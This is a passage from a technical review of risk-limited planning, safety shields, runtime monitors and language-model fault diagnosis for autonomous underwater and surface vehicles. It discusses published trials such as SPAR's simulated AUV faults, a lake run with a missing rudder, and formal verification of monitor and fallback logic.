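| Action | Loss probability with fault | Loss probability without fault | Mission value | Risk if p = 0.3 | Risk if p = 0.6 |
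|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.10 | 0.001 | 1 | 3.07% | 6.04% |
| Slow down | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.67% | 1.24% |
| Surface | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.29% | 0.38% |

At a fault probability of 0.3, continuing exceeds the limit, and slowing down is the more valuable of the two remaining actions. At a fault probability of 0.6, only surfacing stays within the limit. The vehicle should continue up to a fault probability of about 9%, slow down between 9% and 47%, and surface above that. When the fault probability is below about 1%, surfacing is the most dangerous of the three actions.

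The risk of a whole mission can exceed 1% even if each decision stays within a 1% limit. Twenty independent decisions, each with a 0.67% risk of losing the vehicle, give a 12.6% chance of losing it during the mission. A planner therefore has to include future risk. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) combines an immediate failure probability q with a later one q′ as q + (1 − q)q′. For example, a risk of 0.4% now and 0.7% later gives a total of 1.1%, which exceeds a 1% limit although each part is below it.

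If the limit is too strict, there may be no action that meets it. In the AUV example, a limit of 0.1% would exclude all three actions whenever there was any chance of a fault. ConstrainedZero avoids this by adjusting the limit as it searches for a plan, but the original limit is then a target, not a guarantee. A simpler rule for an AUV is to take the least risky action when none meets the limit, and log that it exceeded the limit.

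### Limits and penalties

Instead of setting a limit, engineers can multiply the risk by a penalty, subtract the result from the mission value, and have the vehicle choose the action with the highest total. *Risk-aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (2020) warns that a penalty giving the desired balance may be hard to find or may not exist, and that such planners can switch abruptly from too cautious to too risky and back. In the AUV example, a penalty of about 41 makes the vehicle switch from continuing to slowing down at a fault probability of 9%, as the limit does. Switching from slowing down to surfacing at 47% requires a penalty of about 91, so no single penalty reproduces both switches.

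However, this mismatch is also an argument against the limit. Just above a fault probability of 47%, following the limit reduces the risk of losing the vehicle from 1% to 0.34% but sacrifices 0.6 of a mission. This is worthwhile only if losing the vehicle is at least as bad as losing 91 missions. But an owner who values the vehicle that highly should already want it to slow down at a fault probability of about 4%, where the limit still allows full speed.

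A penalty seems more sensible when the owner bears the whole loss. A limit is better when the vehicle could hurt other people or when a regulator requires a certain failure rate. Moss and colleagues note that such requirements are common in aviation. A planner can use both by applying the limit first and then subtracting a penalty for the remaining risk.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) explains that limiting the average cost is not a substitute for limiting the probability of loss. An average cost of £10,000 could mean a 1% chance of losing a £1 million vehicle or a 10% chance of £100,000 in damage.

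Plans that include random choices can achieve more under the same limit on average risk. At a fault probability of 30%, an AUV that continued in 14% of cases and slowed down in the rest would have an average risk of 1% and an average mission value of 0.74 instead of 0.7. Most owners would probably reject this because the vehicle would deliberately take a 3% risk in about one case in seven.

### Planning under partial observation

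So far the fault probability has been fixed, but a vehicle can often act to learn more about a fault. The standard model for such decisions is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It describes the vehicle's possible states, its actions and observations, and a reward for each outcome. The vehicle cannot observe its state directly, so its software keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

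b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

T is the probability that action a takes the vehicle from state s to s′, and O is the probability of observing o in s′. The filtering is the same as in a hidden Markov model, except that the vehicle's actions affect both the state and the observations. The planner chooses an action for each belief, so it can assign value to actions that produce useful information.

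Suppose the AUV has a fault probability of 60%. Surfacing is the only one of the three actions within the limit, but the vehicle could first make a short test turn. The turn is slow 70% of the time if a thruster is damaged and 10% of the time if it is healthy, and the test itself has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss. There are two possible outcomes:

- **Normal turn (54% chance):** The fault probability falls to 33%, and the vehicle can slow down instead of surfacing.
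- **Slow turn (46% chance):** The fault probability rises to 91%, and the vehicle surfaces.

The expected mission value is 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 0.1, or about 0.42, compared with 0.1 for surfacing immediately. The risk rises from 0.38% to about 0.71%, still within the limit. If each turn provides independent evidence, three normal turns in a row would reduce the fault probability to about 5%, which is low enough to continue at full speed.

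The test has to produce different results for the faults it is meant to distinguish. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) describes distinct faults that are indistinguishable under a particular sequence of commands, so the commands need careful design. A perception fault can also look different from different views, so the simulated spacecraft in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) adjusts its orientation near an asteroid.

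Some tests can run without interrupting the mission. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) contrasts methods that suspend normal operation with pervasive diagnosis, which gathers as much information as possible during the mission. For example, an AUV following a pipe could check its thrusters at the next bend instead of making a separate test turn.

Caltech's *new approach to autonomous vehicle safety* describes s-FEAST, a planner that tests for faults while avoiding collisions. Spacecraft engineers usually rely on backup hardware, which adds weight and cost, or on a safe mode in which the spacecraft waits for help from the ground. When s-FEAST detects unexpected data, it searches many possible futures for test actions that are likely to reveal the fault without causing a collision. The spacecraft takes those actions, and control then returns to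 the normal software. The researchers demonstrated s-FEAST on a robot floating on air bearings above a flat floor and adapted it to a ground vehicle.

In one set of simulations, a spacecraft moved at 1 m/s towards an obstacle 10 metres away with both braking thrusters dead. It remained safe in 62% of trials when s-FEAST simulated 80 futures at each step, and in 78% when it simulated 200. A controller that checked the safety of the next step but did not test for faults kept the spacecraft safe in only 40%. Testing for faults helped a great deal but did not make this severe failure safe, although s-FEAST aimed for a 90% chance of safety at each step.

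### Shields

A planner may contain learned components or programming errors, so engineers need a separate way to enforce its safety limits. A shield uses a model of the vehicle to remove unsafe actions and lets the planner choose among the rest. A Simplex switch instead hands control to a specific fallback controller.

*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes pre-shields, which remove unsafe actions before the planner chooses, from post-shields, which replace an unsafe choice afterwards. In the AUV example, when the fault probability is 30%, a pre-shield with a 1% limit would let the planner choose only between slowing down and surfacing.

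Classical shields block any action that could lead to an unsafe outcome, however unlikely, which is too strict for most real missions. Probabilistic shields allow some risk at each step, but this does not limit the total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave every safe plan unchanged.

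To see why, suppose the limit is 50% and a vehicle is equally likely to arrive at place A or place B. At each place, one action is certain to destroy the vehicle and another is harmless. A plan that takes the destructive action at only one of the two places has a total risk of 50%, which meets the limit. When the vehicle arrives at A, the shield has no information about what the planner would have done at B. If the shield allows the destructive action at both places, the total risk can reach 100%. If it blocks the action at either place, it interferes with a plan that meets the limit.

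Heck and colleagues offer several compromises:

- **Optimistic shields** assume that the planner would behave as safely as possible elsewhere. They track the extra risk it has taken and allow only the safest actions once that risk exceeds the limit. In tests they blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but their safety guarantee is weak.
- **Pessimistic shields** assume the worst behaviour elsewhere. They guarantee the limit, but in tests they allowed the same actions as classical shields.
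- **Incremental shields** learn from recorded sequences of situations and actions which further actions they can safely allow. They keep the guarantee and allow significantly more than the other safe shields, but may need a large number of recorded sequences.

The incremental approach seems the most promising for AUVs that repeat similar surveys, since earlier missions could provide the recordings. Like any shield, it also needs a model that includes everything relevant to safety. Könighofer and colleagues note that calculating the safe actions for every state in advance can take a lot of time and storage. Calculating them during operation avoids this but may not finish in time. An AUV that can hover safely may be able to wait for the result, but a moving aircraft usually cannot.

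Shields also have to work when the vehicle's state is uncertain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) defines a shield on the set of all states the vehicle might be in. The number of possible sets can grow exponentially, so *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller sub-shields. In the experiments of *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023), an unshielded planner sometimes entered unsafe states. Shields prevented this, and the search time for each step was comparable.

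A shield that only prevents harm might block every action or let the vehicle wait forever. These three methods therefore use "reach-avoid" requirements, under which the vehicle must avoid unsafe states and be able to reach its goal.

### Checking safety and mission feasibility together

Mission feasibility means that the vehicle can still reach its remaining goals within its energy, time and other limits. For an AUV, the energy part of the test is

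energy left ≥ energy for remaining tasks + energy to return + reserve.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, test feasibility and safety together before a road vehicle carries out a command. A command can be safe at every moment and still ruin the mission, for example by skipping a required checkpoint. Their monitor accepts a command only if it passes both tests:

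- **Platform safety:** The distance to a collision, the time to a collision and the margin to the edge of the road all stay above set minimums.
- **Mission feasibility:** The vehicle can still pass its required checkpoints and reach its goal without entering a restricted region or exceeding its remaining fuel budget.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the current state of the vehicle and its mission progress.
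2. Predict the vehicle's state one step ahead, assuming it follows the proposed command.
3. Update the predicted mission progress.
4. If either test fails, reject the command and use the fallback, which stays in lane and slows down.
5. Otherwise, repeat steps 2 to 4 until the monitor has checked a set number of future steps, then accept the command.

Tsai and Hariri tested this in highway-env, a simple driving simulator, by introducing faults into the mission commands. The faults made the car miss checkpoints, enter restricted zones or lose too much time. They ran each method 108 times, with three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts.

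| Method | Missions completed | Infeasibility detection rate | Restricted-zone violations | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.44 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Mission check of current state only | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 30.3 |
| Safety check of future states only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| ORCA collision avoidance | 0.40 | 0 | 0.41 | 49.6 |
| Simplex safety monitor | 0.44 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
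| Joint check of future states | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 5.4 |

The joint monitor raised mission success from 0.44 to 0.73 and reduced restricted-zone violations from 0.31 to 0.15, while taking only 0.08 milliseconds per step. The 95% margins of error on the success rates are about 0.09, so the improvement in success is unlikely to be due to chance. However, these margins are calculated as if the runs were independent, and runs that share a seed or layout may not be fully independent.

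The safety-only methods detected no infeasible missions because they had no information about checkpoints or fuel. The current-state mission monitor detected many problems but did not improve mission success, because it often intervened too late. The joint monitor's success also depended on how far ahead it looked, rising from 0.52 with one future step to 0.72 with four and 0.73 with eight.

The monitor also rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands in runs without faults. The rate varied with the lookahead length but showed no steady trend. These rates are rough estimates because the mission success rates in this test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests there may have been as few as six runs per setting.

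The planner in the main experiment followed hand-written rules. In a smaller pilot with 36 runs per method, Tsai and Hariri used a pretrained neural network instead, and the joint monitor raised success from 0.28 to 0.75. This is encouraging for learned planners, but the pilot used the same simple simulator and fault types as the main experiment.

Tsai and Hariri analyzed 30 failed runs. The fallback activated in all 30, but 24 still involved a platform-safety failure, such as a violation of the collision or road-edge limits. Detection was late or absent in nine. They mainly blame the weak fallback, especially in dense traffic, and propose better recovery and replanning. That seems right, but 24 safety failures in 108 runs is a high rate for a monitor that explicitly checks safety. They do not give the corresponding number for the other methods, so it is unclear whether the joint monitor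 made driving safer or only helped the car complete more missions.

An AUV could use the same algorithm with battery charge in place of fuel and shipping lanes as restricted regions. The yes-or-no feasibility test would have to change, though, because the energy needed for the return trip depends on uncertain currents. A better test would estimate the probability of getting home and count the chance of failure toward the risk limit.

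### Who sets the risk limit and the value of the mission

People have to choose the risk limit that a planner applies. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, the planner takes the acceptable operational risk and the mission objectives as inputs, and both have to be ready before the dive.

An owner can reasonably decide how much risk to take with their own vehicle. Risks to divers, ships or the environment need separate and usually much lower limits, and a regulator or other independent body should have a say in setting them. Otherwise, an owner could use the value of a survey to justify endangering people who gain nothing from it.

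Estimating the mission values may be easier than it looks, because the limit uses only their order. In the AUV example, reducing the value of slowing down from 0.7 to 0.3 would not change any decision. The exact values matter when the planner uses penalties or decides whether a test action is worth its risk.

The values should also change during the mission. Near the end of a survey, an AUV may carry days of data that would be lost with it, while the remaining survey lines add little. Returning early may then be best, even though Sun and colleagues found that late aborts are not worthwhile. Their model treats a mission as a complete success or a failure, but a partly finished survey still has value.

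### How errors in the status estimate affect the choice

Small errors matter most near a switching point. If the true fault probability in the AUV example is 45% but the monitor estimates 50%, the vehicle surfaces unnecessarily and loses most of the mission's value. If the true probability is 20% but the monitor estimates 5%, the vehicle continues at full speed because the planner calculates a risk of 0.6%, when the actual risk is 2.1%, twice the limit.

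The method for calculating risk can introduce even larger errors. In one example from *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023), numerical integration put the probability of a collision at 14.8%, while other methods gave values from 0.46% to 50%. In another, a robot was limited to actions with at most a 1% probability of collision. Three existing methods overestimated the risk of every available action, so the robot stopped before an obstacle. With a more accurate estimate, it reached its goal.

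Many models of how faults develop assume that a defective part is equally likely to fail in each minute, however long it has been defective. In a drone case study, Sun and colleagues found that this assumption, when wrong, could raise the cost of the resulting decisions by nearly 20%.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) designed a shield that accounts for uncertainty in a learned component's error rates. They use labelled data to calculate a range for each error rate, then track all the beliefs that are consistent with those ranges. The shield allows an action only if it is safe enough under all these beliefs.

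Suppose the AUV's fault probability is 40% and a diagnosis then indicates that the thruster is healthy. The diagnosis gives false alarms for 10% of healthy thrusters, and it missed 10 of 100 damaged ones in testing. If the true miss rate is 10%, the fault probability falls to about 7%, so the vehicle may continue. But 10 misses in 100 tests are also consistent with a true miss rate of about 18%. In that case, the fault probability would be about 12% and the risk of continuing would be 1.3%, so a cautious shield would require the vehicle to slow down or surface.

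In four simulated tasks, including aircraft taxiing and obstacle avoidance, Scarbro and Mangal's methods improved safety compared with earlier shields. Their guarantee depends on the true error rates being within the estimated ranges, and they may not be in unusually murky water. The version with the guarantee was also too slow for the largest models. A version that samples possible beliefs can handle larger models, but without the same guarantee.

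Even without a full shield of this kind, engineers can calculate the best action at each end of the plausible range of fault probabilities. If the two actions are the same, a more precise estimate would not help. If they differ, a short test may be worth the time and risk. Without a test, the vehicle should take an action that meets the limit across the whole range.

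## Using language models to diagnose unexpected faults and replan

A planner can only weigh the faults on its list, and no list includes every possible failure. When the battery pack of the AUV Tethys slid forward in 2013, its software eventually detected a problem but could not determine the cause or a suitable response. Several groups now use language models to do this. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text that writes an answer to a written request, called a prompt. It may have learned enough about engineering to suggest causes that the vehicle's designers never considered. But it can also write a convincing explanation that is wrong, so researchers put other software between the model and the motors.

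### Dividing the work

In the usual design, conventional software controls the vehicle and watches for abnormal behaviour. When it raises an alarm, it builds a prompt from recent sensor readings, the state of the motors and battery, the mission's goals and the available actions. The language model returns a diagnosis and a plan. A deterministic checker, which always gives the same result for the same plan, then accepts or rejects the plan.

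Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, argue for a narrower role. In their experience at a NATO maritime research centre, much of the effort in sea trials goes into understanding ambiguous faults. For example, a sensor program restarts, the acoustic link gets worse, and the sonar that measures speed over the seabed intermittently loses the bottom. Each event is manageable alone, but an operator has to work out which came first and what it caused. Celi and colleagues would use language models to write timelines of such events, rank possible causes and compare a few feasible changes of plan. The operator and validated planning tools would still make the decision. This limit is sensible when someone can review the model's answer, but nobody can do so for an AUV under ice.

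### What a plan checker can catch

A checker can enforce any limit that engineers can write down. For example, it can reject a plan with a missing value, an unknown command, a waypoint outside the permitted area, an impossible speed or too little energy for the trip home.

Checking that a plan solves the right problem is much harder than checking its format. If an AUV can no longer control its pitch and the language model writes a correctly formatted mission file for continuing the mission, a format check will accept it.

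The limits used to check a plan can also depend on the diagnosis. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* gives a formula for a vehicle's minimum turning radius. For the vehicle's published length and rudder range, the formula gives about 1.1 metres with both rudders working. With one rudder missing, the researchers put the limit at about 10 metres. A checker that assumed a healthy vehicle would approve a turn with a 4-metre radius, which the damaged vehicle could not make. Engineers can reduce this problem by checking each plan against the worst plausible damage, or by having the vehicle make a short test turn first.

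### SPAR's 480 simulated trials

*A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* describes the most informative test so far. The platform, SPAR, connects a language model to the control software of Odyssey II, an older research AUV, in a physics simulation. The fault resembles the one on Tethys. Partway through the mission, the vehicle's centre of gravity moves forward by 5 or 50 millimetres, which pushes the nose down.

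The elevator, a fin that controls pitch, can correct a small shift. Its force grows roughly with the square of the vehicle's speed, so it can correct a shift of about 40 millimetres at the descent speed of 1.45 m/s, but only 24 millimetres at the cruising speed of 1.13 m/s. The vehicle should therefore continue after the 5-millimetre shift and abort after the 50-millimetre one, during both descent and cruise. To abort, it drops a weight and floats up.

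The prompt described the symptom without naming the fault. It included telemetry and reference notes on eight subjects, such as buoyancy, propulsion and stability. The researchers wrote three versions of the prompt, from a full one with equations to a minimal one. They tested four models with each prompt, shift and flight phase, ten times per combination, for a total of 480 trials. One of the models, GPT-5.5, is a large commercial model from OpenAI, and the other three can run on a single desktop graphics card.

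A diagnosis counted as correct if the model's top three causes included the shifted mass or a physically equivalent cause. A separate language model judged the diagnoses, and ordinary code checked each decision to continue or abort against the physics. In the table, the diagnosis range covers the three prompts, and each decision figure comes from 30 trials.

| Model | True cause in top three | Correct: mild fault, cruise | Correct: mild fault, descent | Correct: severe fault, cruise | Correct: severe fault, descent |
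|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85–90% | 93% | 90% | 100% | 33% |
| Nemotron Nano 12B | 60–78% | 3% | 7% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30–42% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 10–28% | 53% | 27% | 93% | 80% |

The choice of prompt had no clear effect on whether the true cause was among the top three, but it seemed to affect its rank. GPT-5.5 ranked the true cause first in 75% of trials with the full prompt, 70% with the middle one, and 43% with the shortest. With 40 trials per prompt, the drop with the shortest prompt is unlikely to be due to chance.

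GPT-5.5 did worst on the severe fault during descent, when it continued in two thirds of the trials. This is probably because a descending vehicle is supposed to point down and sink, so the fault looks like an exaggerated version of normal behaviour. During cruise, the same motion is obviously wrong. In both phases, though, the severe shift drives the elevator to its 30-degree stop without bringing the nose up. Conventional software can easily detect this with a test like the one Raanan and colleagues introduced in 2015.

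### Why diagnosis and decision need separate scores

Gemma aborted in every trial. If the researchers had tested only severe faults, it would have earned a perfect score, but so would a program that always aborted without reading any sensors. Nemotron was the best of the three smaller models at diagnosis, but its decisions were correct in only about 48% of trials, slightly worse than always aborting. gpt-oss was the worst at diagnosis but made the best decisions of the three, with about 63% correct.

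The published totals also show that the models' diagnoses and decisions often disagreed within single trials. GPT-5.5 left the true cause out of its top three in 16 of 120 trials, and it wrongly continued in 20 of the 30 trials with a severe fault during descent. Even if all 16 missed diagnoses were among those 20, it listed the true cause in at least four trials but still kept an uncontrollable vehicle diving. Gemma aborted correctly in 60 trials but listed the true cause in only about 44 of its 120, so at least 16 of its correct decisions came with a wrong diagnosis.

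Wrong diagnoses and wrong decisions need different remedies. If the model diagnoses the fault correctly but chooses the wrong action, conventional software can take over the decision by calculating how much control the vehicle has left. A model that chooses the right action despite a wrong diagnosis may choose wrongly when another fault looks similar but needs a different response.

An average score for decisions can also mislead, because aborting unnecessarily loses a mission, while continuing with a severe fault can lose the vehicle. GPT-5.5 was right in 79% of trials and Gemma in 50%. Suppose that mild and severe faults are equally common and that continuing with a severe one always loses the vehicle. Always aborting then has a lower expected cost than following GPT-5.5 if the vehicle is worth more than about three missions. If only one fault in ten is severe, the threshold rises to about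 25 missions, but many AUVs are worth more than that.

### A lake run with a missing rudder

LASSA tested the same division of labour on a 1.8-metre vehicle in a calm lake. The vehicle normally steers with an upper and a lower rudder, and the researchers removed the lower one before launch. The software raises an alarm if any of three conditions holds for five checks in a row, which takes half a second: the vehicle is more than 3 metres off its route, its heading error is too large, or a sensor reports a rudder fault.

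The first route had 4-metre turns at 2 knots, which were deliberately too tight so that the alarm would go off. The vehicle swung wide at the first turn, and the language model then proposed 12-metre turns at 1 knot. The sideways acceleration in a turn is v²/R, so the new route required only a twelfth as much. The checker confirmed that the route stayed clear of the lake's edge, that the speed was allowed, and that the damaged vehicle could make the turns. The vehicle then completed its mission. In a separate run with both rudders in place, the alarm did not go off.

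*LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* reports just these two lake runs, one with the fault and one without. They show that the parts can work together on a real vehicle, but they are weak evidence that the model can diagnose an unexpected fault:

- The prompt design includes the rudder sensor's reading and the limits that the checker enforces. The model may only have had to pick a turning radius above a number it already had.
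- The researchers had measured the turning limit for this exact fault in earlier trials, which is impossible for a fault that nobody expects.
- By the published rule, the rudder sensor should have raised the alarm at launch. The alarm came at the first turn, so it is unclear what the sensor contributed.
- The healthy vehicle strayed up to 2.8 metres from its route, barely under the 3-metre threshold, and its GPS receiver was only accurate to about 10 metres. More runs would probably have produced false alarms.

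The evaluation also included no comparison with a fixed rule, such as halving the speed and tripling the turning radius whenever the vehicle leaves its route. That rule would have produced the same speed and turning radius.

The plan passed on the first attempt, so the lake run did not test how the software handles a rejected plan. When a plan fails, the software adds the names of the failed checks to the prompt and asks for another. After a set number of failures, the vehicle slows to its minimum speed and holds its last heading. This is a poor fallback in a lake, because any fixed heading eventually leads to the shore. The checker also represents the water as a convex polygon, which has no holes and so cannot represent an island or a moored boat.

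The researchers also simulated a sideways current and a biased speed sensor. For the current, which was 0.3 m/s, the model proposed a steady rudder correction, and the vehicle reached its target. For the biased sensor, the model proposed giving its readings less weight, which cut the peak position error from 3.3 to 0.8 metres. Neither response fits the plan format that the checker was built for. The software accepted them after simpler checks on the numbers, such as whether the rudder angle was within a safe range, and every such exception makes the checker's approval less meaningful.

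### Choosing a manoeuvre from a camera image

In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) reverse the order, so that software prepares the options before the model chooses. They used vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on a 5-metre research boat. They wanted to handle hazards that a collision-avoidance system might detect only as objects, such as a flag that warns of divers.

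When an alarm goes off, the software finds the water in the camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight, numbered paths that stay on it. The model picks one of these paths or holds position. The boat also holds position if the model's answer is late or invalid. Limiting the model to these choices prevents it from steering the boat into a dock that the software has recognised, but also rules out any escape route outside the camera's view.

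Christensen and colleagues tested the models on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver flag, a person in the water, a fire, or a warning sign. They used an image generator to add the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people marked the acceptable and best choices for each scene. The models answered three times per scene, and the majority answer counted.

| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices | Time per answer |
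|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 68% | 48% | 16 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 60% | 40% | 7 s |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | none |
| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | none |

The best model beat the simple rules, but its margin is uncertain. It made an acceptable choice in 27 of 40 scenes (68%), compared with 20 for always going to starboard. It was also the best of 21 model settings tested on the same scenes, so part of its lead may be luck. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

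Describing the hazard was easier for the models than choosing a path. At its slowest setting, GPT-5 took 59 seconds and scored 0.87 out of 1 for identifying the hazard, explaining its danger and suggesting a general response. GPT-4.1 scored almost as well, at 0.83, in under 6 seconds.

For the fire scenes, the researchers also calculated where the chosen paths would lead. On average, the boat would have been 0.3 metres closer to the fire after 10 seconds and 3.5 metres farther away after a minute. More than half of that 3.5-metre gain came from a single scene. Always keeping course would have brought the boat 4.3 metres closer.

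In five runs on the water, a person triggered the alarm manually near a diver flag. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and the boat followed it at 1 knot until an operator on shore took over with a joystick. All five operators brought the boat safely to a dock, including three who had never driven a boat. But several could not tell whether the software was steering or only making suggestions, and they found its explanations too long to read under pressure.

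In a small, separate test, the automatic alarm flagged all ten edited images of hazards and about 4% of 100 ordinary images. The alarm processes one image every second or two, so it would raise one or two false alarms a minute at that rate, far too many for an operator who supervises several boats.

### Diagnosis with an operator

*A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes AURA, a system that leaves every action to a person. AURA runs a simulated copy of a tethered BlueROV2 alongside the real one and sends both the same commands. If their behaviour differs by more than the usual modelling error, the software raises an alarm. A small language model then describes the difference, and a larger one searches manuals and engineering forums, proposes causes and discusses them with the operator. When the operator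 confirms a diagnosis, AURA stores the case and retrieves it when a similar pattern appears.

Buchholz and colleagues tested this in a tank by physically disturbing or obstructing the robot, repeating each of three kinds of problem five times. The average number of exchanges needed to reach a diagnosis fell from 6.2 without stored cases to 1.8 with five stored cases. An expert's rating of the first description's specificity rose from 2.7 to 4.8 out of 5.

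These figures measure speed and specificity better than accuracy. A discussion ended when the operator was more than 90% confident in a shared explanation, and the highest rating required the system to name the exact cause with extremely high confidence. A system that simply picked the most familiar explanation could do well on both measures if that explanation was usually right. It probably was in this test, because the new problems came from the same three classes as the stored ones. A harder test would use faults that look like a stored case but have a different cause. Buchholz and colleagues have not yet compared AURA with conventional diagnosis but plan to.

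### Delay and power

In SPAR, the smaller models typically took between 45 and 250 seconds per trial on a desktop graphics card. A vehicle moving at 1.13 m/s with its nose 30 degrees down sinks about 25 metres in 45 seconds and 140 metres in 250. Tethys hit the seabed within about three minutes, so the slower models would have finished after the impact.

Faster models help, but the vehicle is safer if it does not depend on the answer arriving in time. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* recommends that conventional software put the vehicle in a safe state before waiting for a plan. The researchers have not tested this. It would work for an AUV that can stop and hover, but one that needs forward speed to control its depth may have to start surfacing before it has a diagnosis. A time limit is also necessary, because Gemma sometimes produced endless output when its reasoning mode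 was on.

Power is another constraint. Even a small language model on a low-power computer can more than double the idle power consumption of an AUV that uses as little power as Tethys. SPAR's design limits this by running the model only after an alarm. For example, a computer that draws 15 watts uses about 1 watt-hour in 250 seconds but 3,600 watt-hours if it stays on for ten days. False alarms would then use little energy, provided the computer can switch off completely between them.

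None of these studies ran its language model on board a vehicle. SPAR is a simulation, LASSA's model ran on shore over a mobile network, AURA's ran on a ground computer, and Christensen and colleagues used commercial online services. The claim that such models can work on an AUV's own computer and battery is plausible but still needs testing at sea.

### Random variation and plausible wrong explanations

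A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. The ten repetitions in SPAR were valuable for this reason.

Christensen and colleagues dealt with variation by taking a majority vote of three answers and holding position if all three differed. But they used a single answer on the water, so the results in the table may not apply to the boat.

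Majority voting only helps when the model is usually right. In SPAR's severe descent trials, GPT-5.5 was right a third of the time. If its answers were independent, a majority of three would be right only 26% of the time. A more cautious rule, aborting if any of the three answers is to abort, would be right 70% of the time but would raise needless aborts after mild faults from about 8% to 23%. Real answers to the same prompt probably share mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

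A plausible but wrong explanation is harder to deal with, because neither a format check nor a vote will expose it. In SPAR, the weaker models often diagnosed a failed elevator even though the telemetry showed it moving as commanded. Extra calculation did not help much. Of the smaller models, gpt-oss used equations most often, but often after it had already identified the elevator as the cause.

The same thing happened with the harbour images. Some answers recommended slowing down or keeping clear without identifying the hazard. An operator could easily mistake this for understanding, since the advice is reasonable almost anywhere. The diver flag caused the most trouble, with about 64% of the answers for those scenes in the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers.

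Researchers have proposed several remedies, including shorter prompts that guide the model through the diagnosis in stages, retrieval of only the relevant engineering notes, and extra training on vehicle faults, but there is limited evidence that these work. Nemotron followed the requested procedure most consistently and gave the best diagnoses among the smaller models, but a comparison of three models cannot show that following the procedure improved its diagnoses. AURA's stored cases made its descriptions more specific, but the doubts already mentioned about their accuracy remain.

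A more promising remedy is to have conventional software test each explanation against the measurements before the vehicle acts on it. For example, if the elevator has failed, its position should differ from the command, whereas if the centre of gravity has moved forward, the elevator should follow its command but have to push harder than usual to keep the nose up. Comparing the elevator's position with its command takes a few lines of code and would have ruled out the most common wrong diagnosis in SPAR. For a fault that nobody anticipated, the model would have to propose the test as well as the cause, and engineers would need to limit the test to measurements and manoeuvres that are safe to try.

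## Proving properties of the monitor and its fallback

Shields, plan checkers and Simplex switches all rely on conventional software to overrule a learned component. Tests show that this software works in the cases someone tried, whereas a proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions. Engineers may want to prove three separate claims, and a proof of one does not establish the others:

- The monitor's code does what its specification requires.
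- The switching logic always leaves the vehicle in a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe.
- The outputs of the learned components stay within stated bounds for a stated set of inputs.

A proof about a controller's design may not hold for its code, because programs are usually more complicated than the designs they implement. A textbook heading controller calculates a steering command from the heading error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, but real code may also filter out noise, adjust its settings and limit the command. *Case Study: Verifying Safety of a UUV Heading PID Controller* demonstrates a way to extend proofs about the textbook version to the source code of an underwater vehicle. Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM*, instead modelled an autonomous underwater vehicle's behaviour as a state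 machine and used Isabelle, software that checks proofs mechanically, to show that the model meets its requirements. Their proof applies to a real vehicle only if its code matches the model.

The claim about switching has a short proof by induction. Let R be the recoverable set. The vehicle starts in R. At each check, the main controller may act only if every state the vehicle could reach by the next check is in R. Otherwise the fallback acts, and it never takes the vehicle out of R. Either way, the vehicle is still in R at the next check.

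The argument assumes that every check happens on time, that the state estimate is accurate, and that the motion model includes the vehicle's worst behaviour.

### Turning a rule into an automaton

Runtime verification checks a running system against a precisely written rule. The BlueROV2 software of Stojcsics and colleagues loiters when it has not detected the pipe for 120 seconds, and an engineer might write the requirement as "if the pipe is lost for 120 seconds, begin loitering within 5 seconds". Temporal logic expresses such rules as formulas:

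G( H[0,120] lost → F[0,5] loitering ).

G means "at every moment", H[0,120] means "throughout the last 120 seconds", and F[0,5] means "at some moment in the next 5 seconds".

Writing the formula reveals a case that the English sentence leaves open. If the pipe reappears after 122 seconds, the formula still requires the vehicle to loiter, although it should go back to following the pipe. Replacing "loitering" with "loitering or pipe detected" fixes this.

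Software can check the corrected rule with a timed automaton, which is a set of states with a clock:

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe visible | Pipe lost | Searching, with the clock set to 0 |
| Searching | Pipe detected | Pipe visible |
| Searching | Clock reaches 120 | Response due |
| Response due | Pipe detected | Pipe visible |
| Response due | Vehicle is loitering | Loitering |
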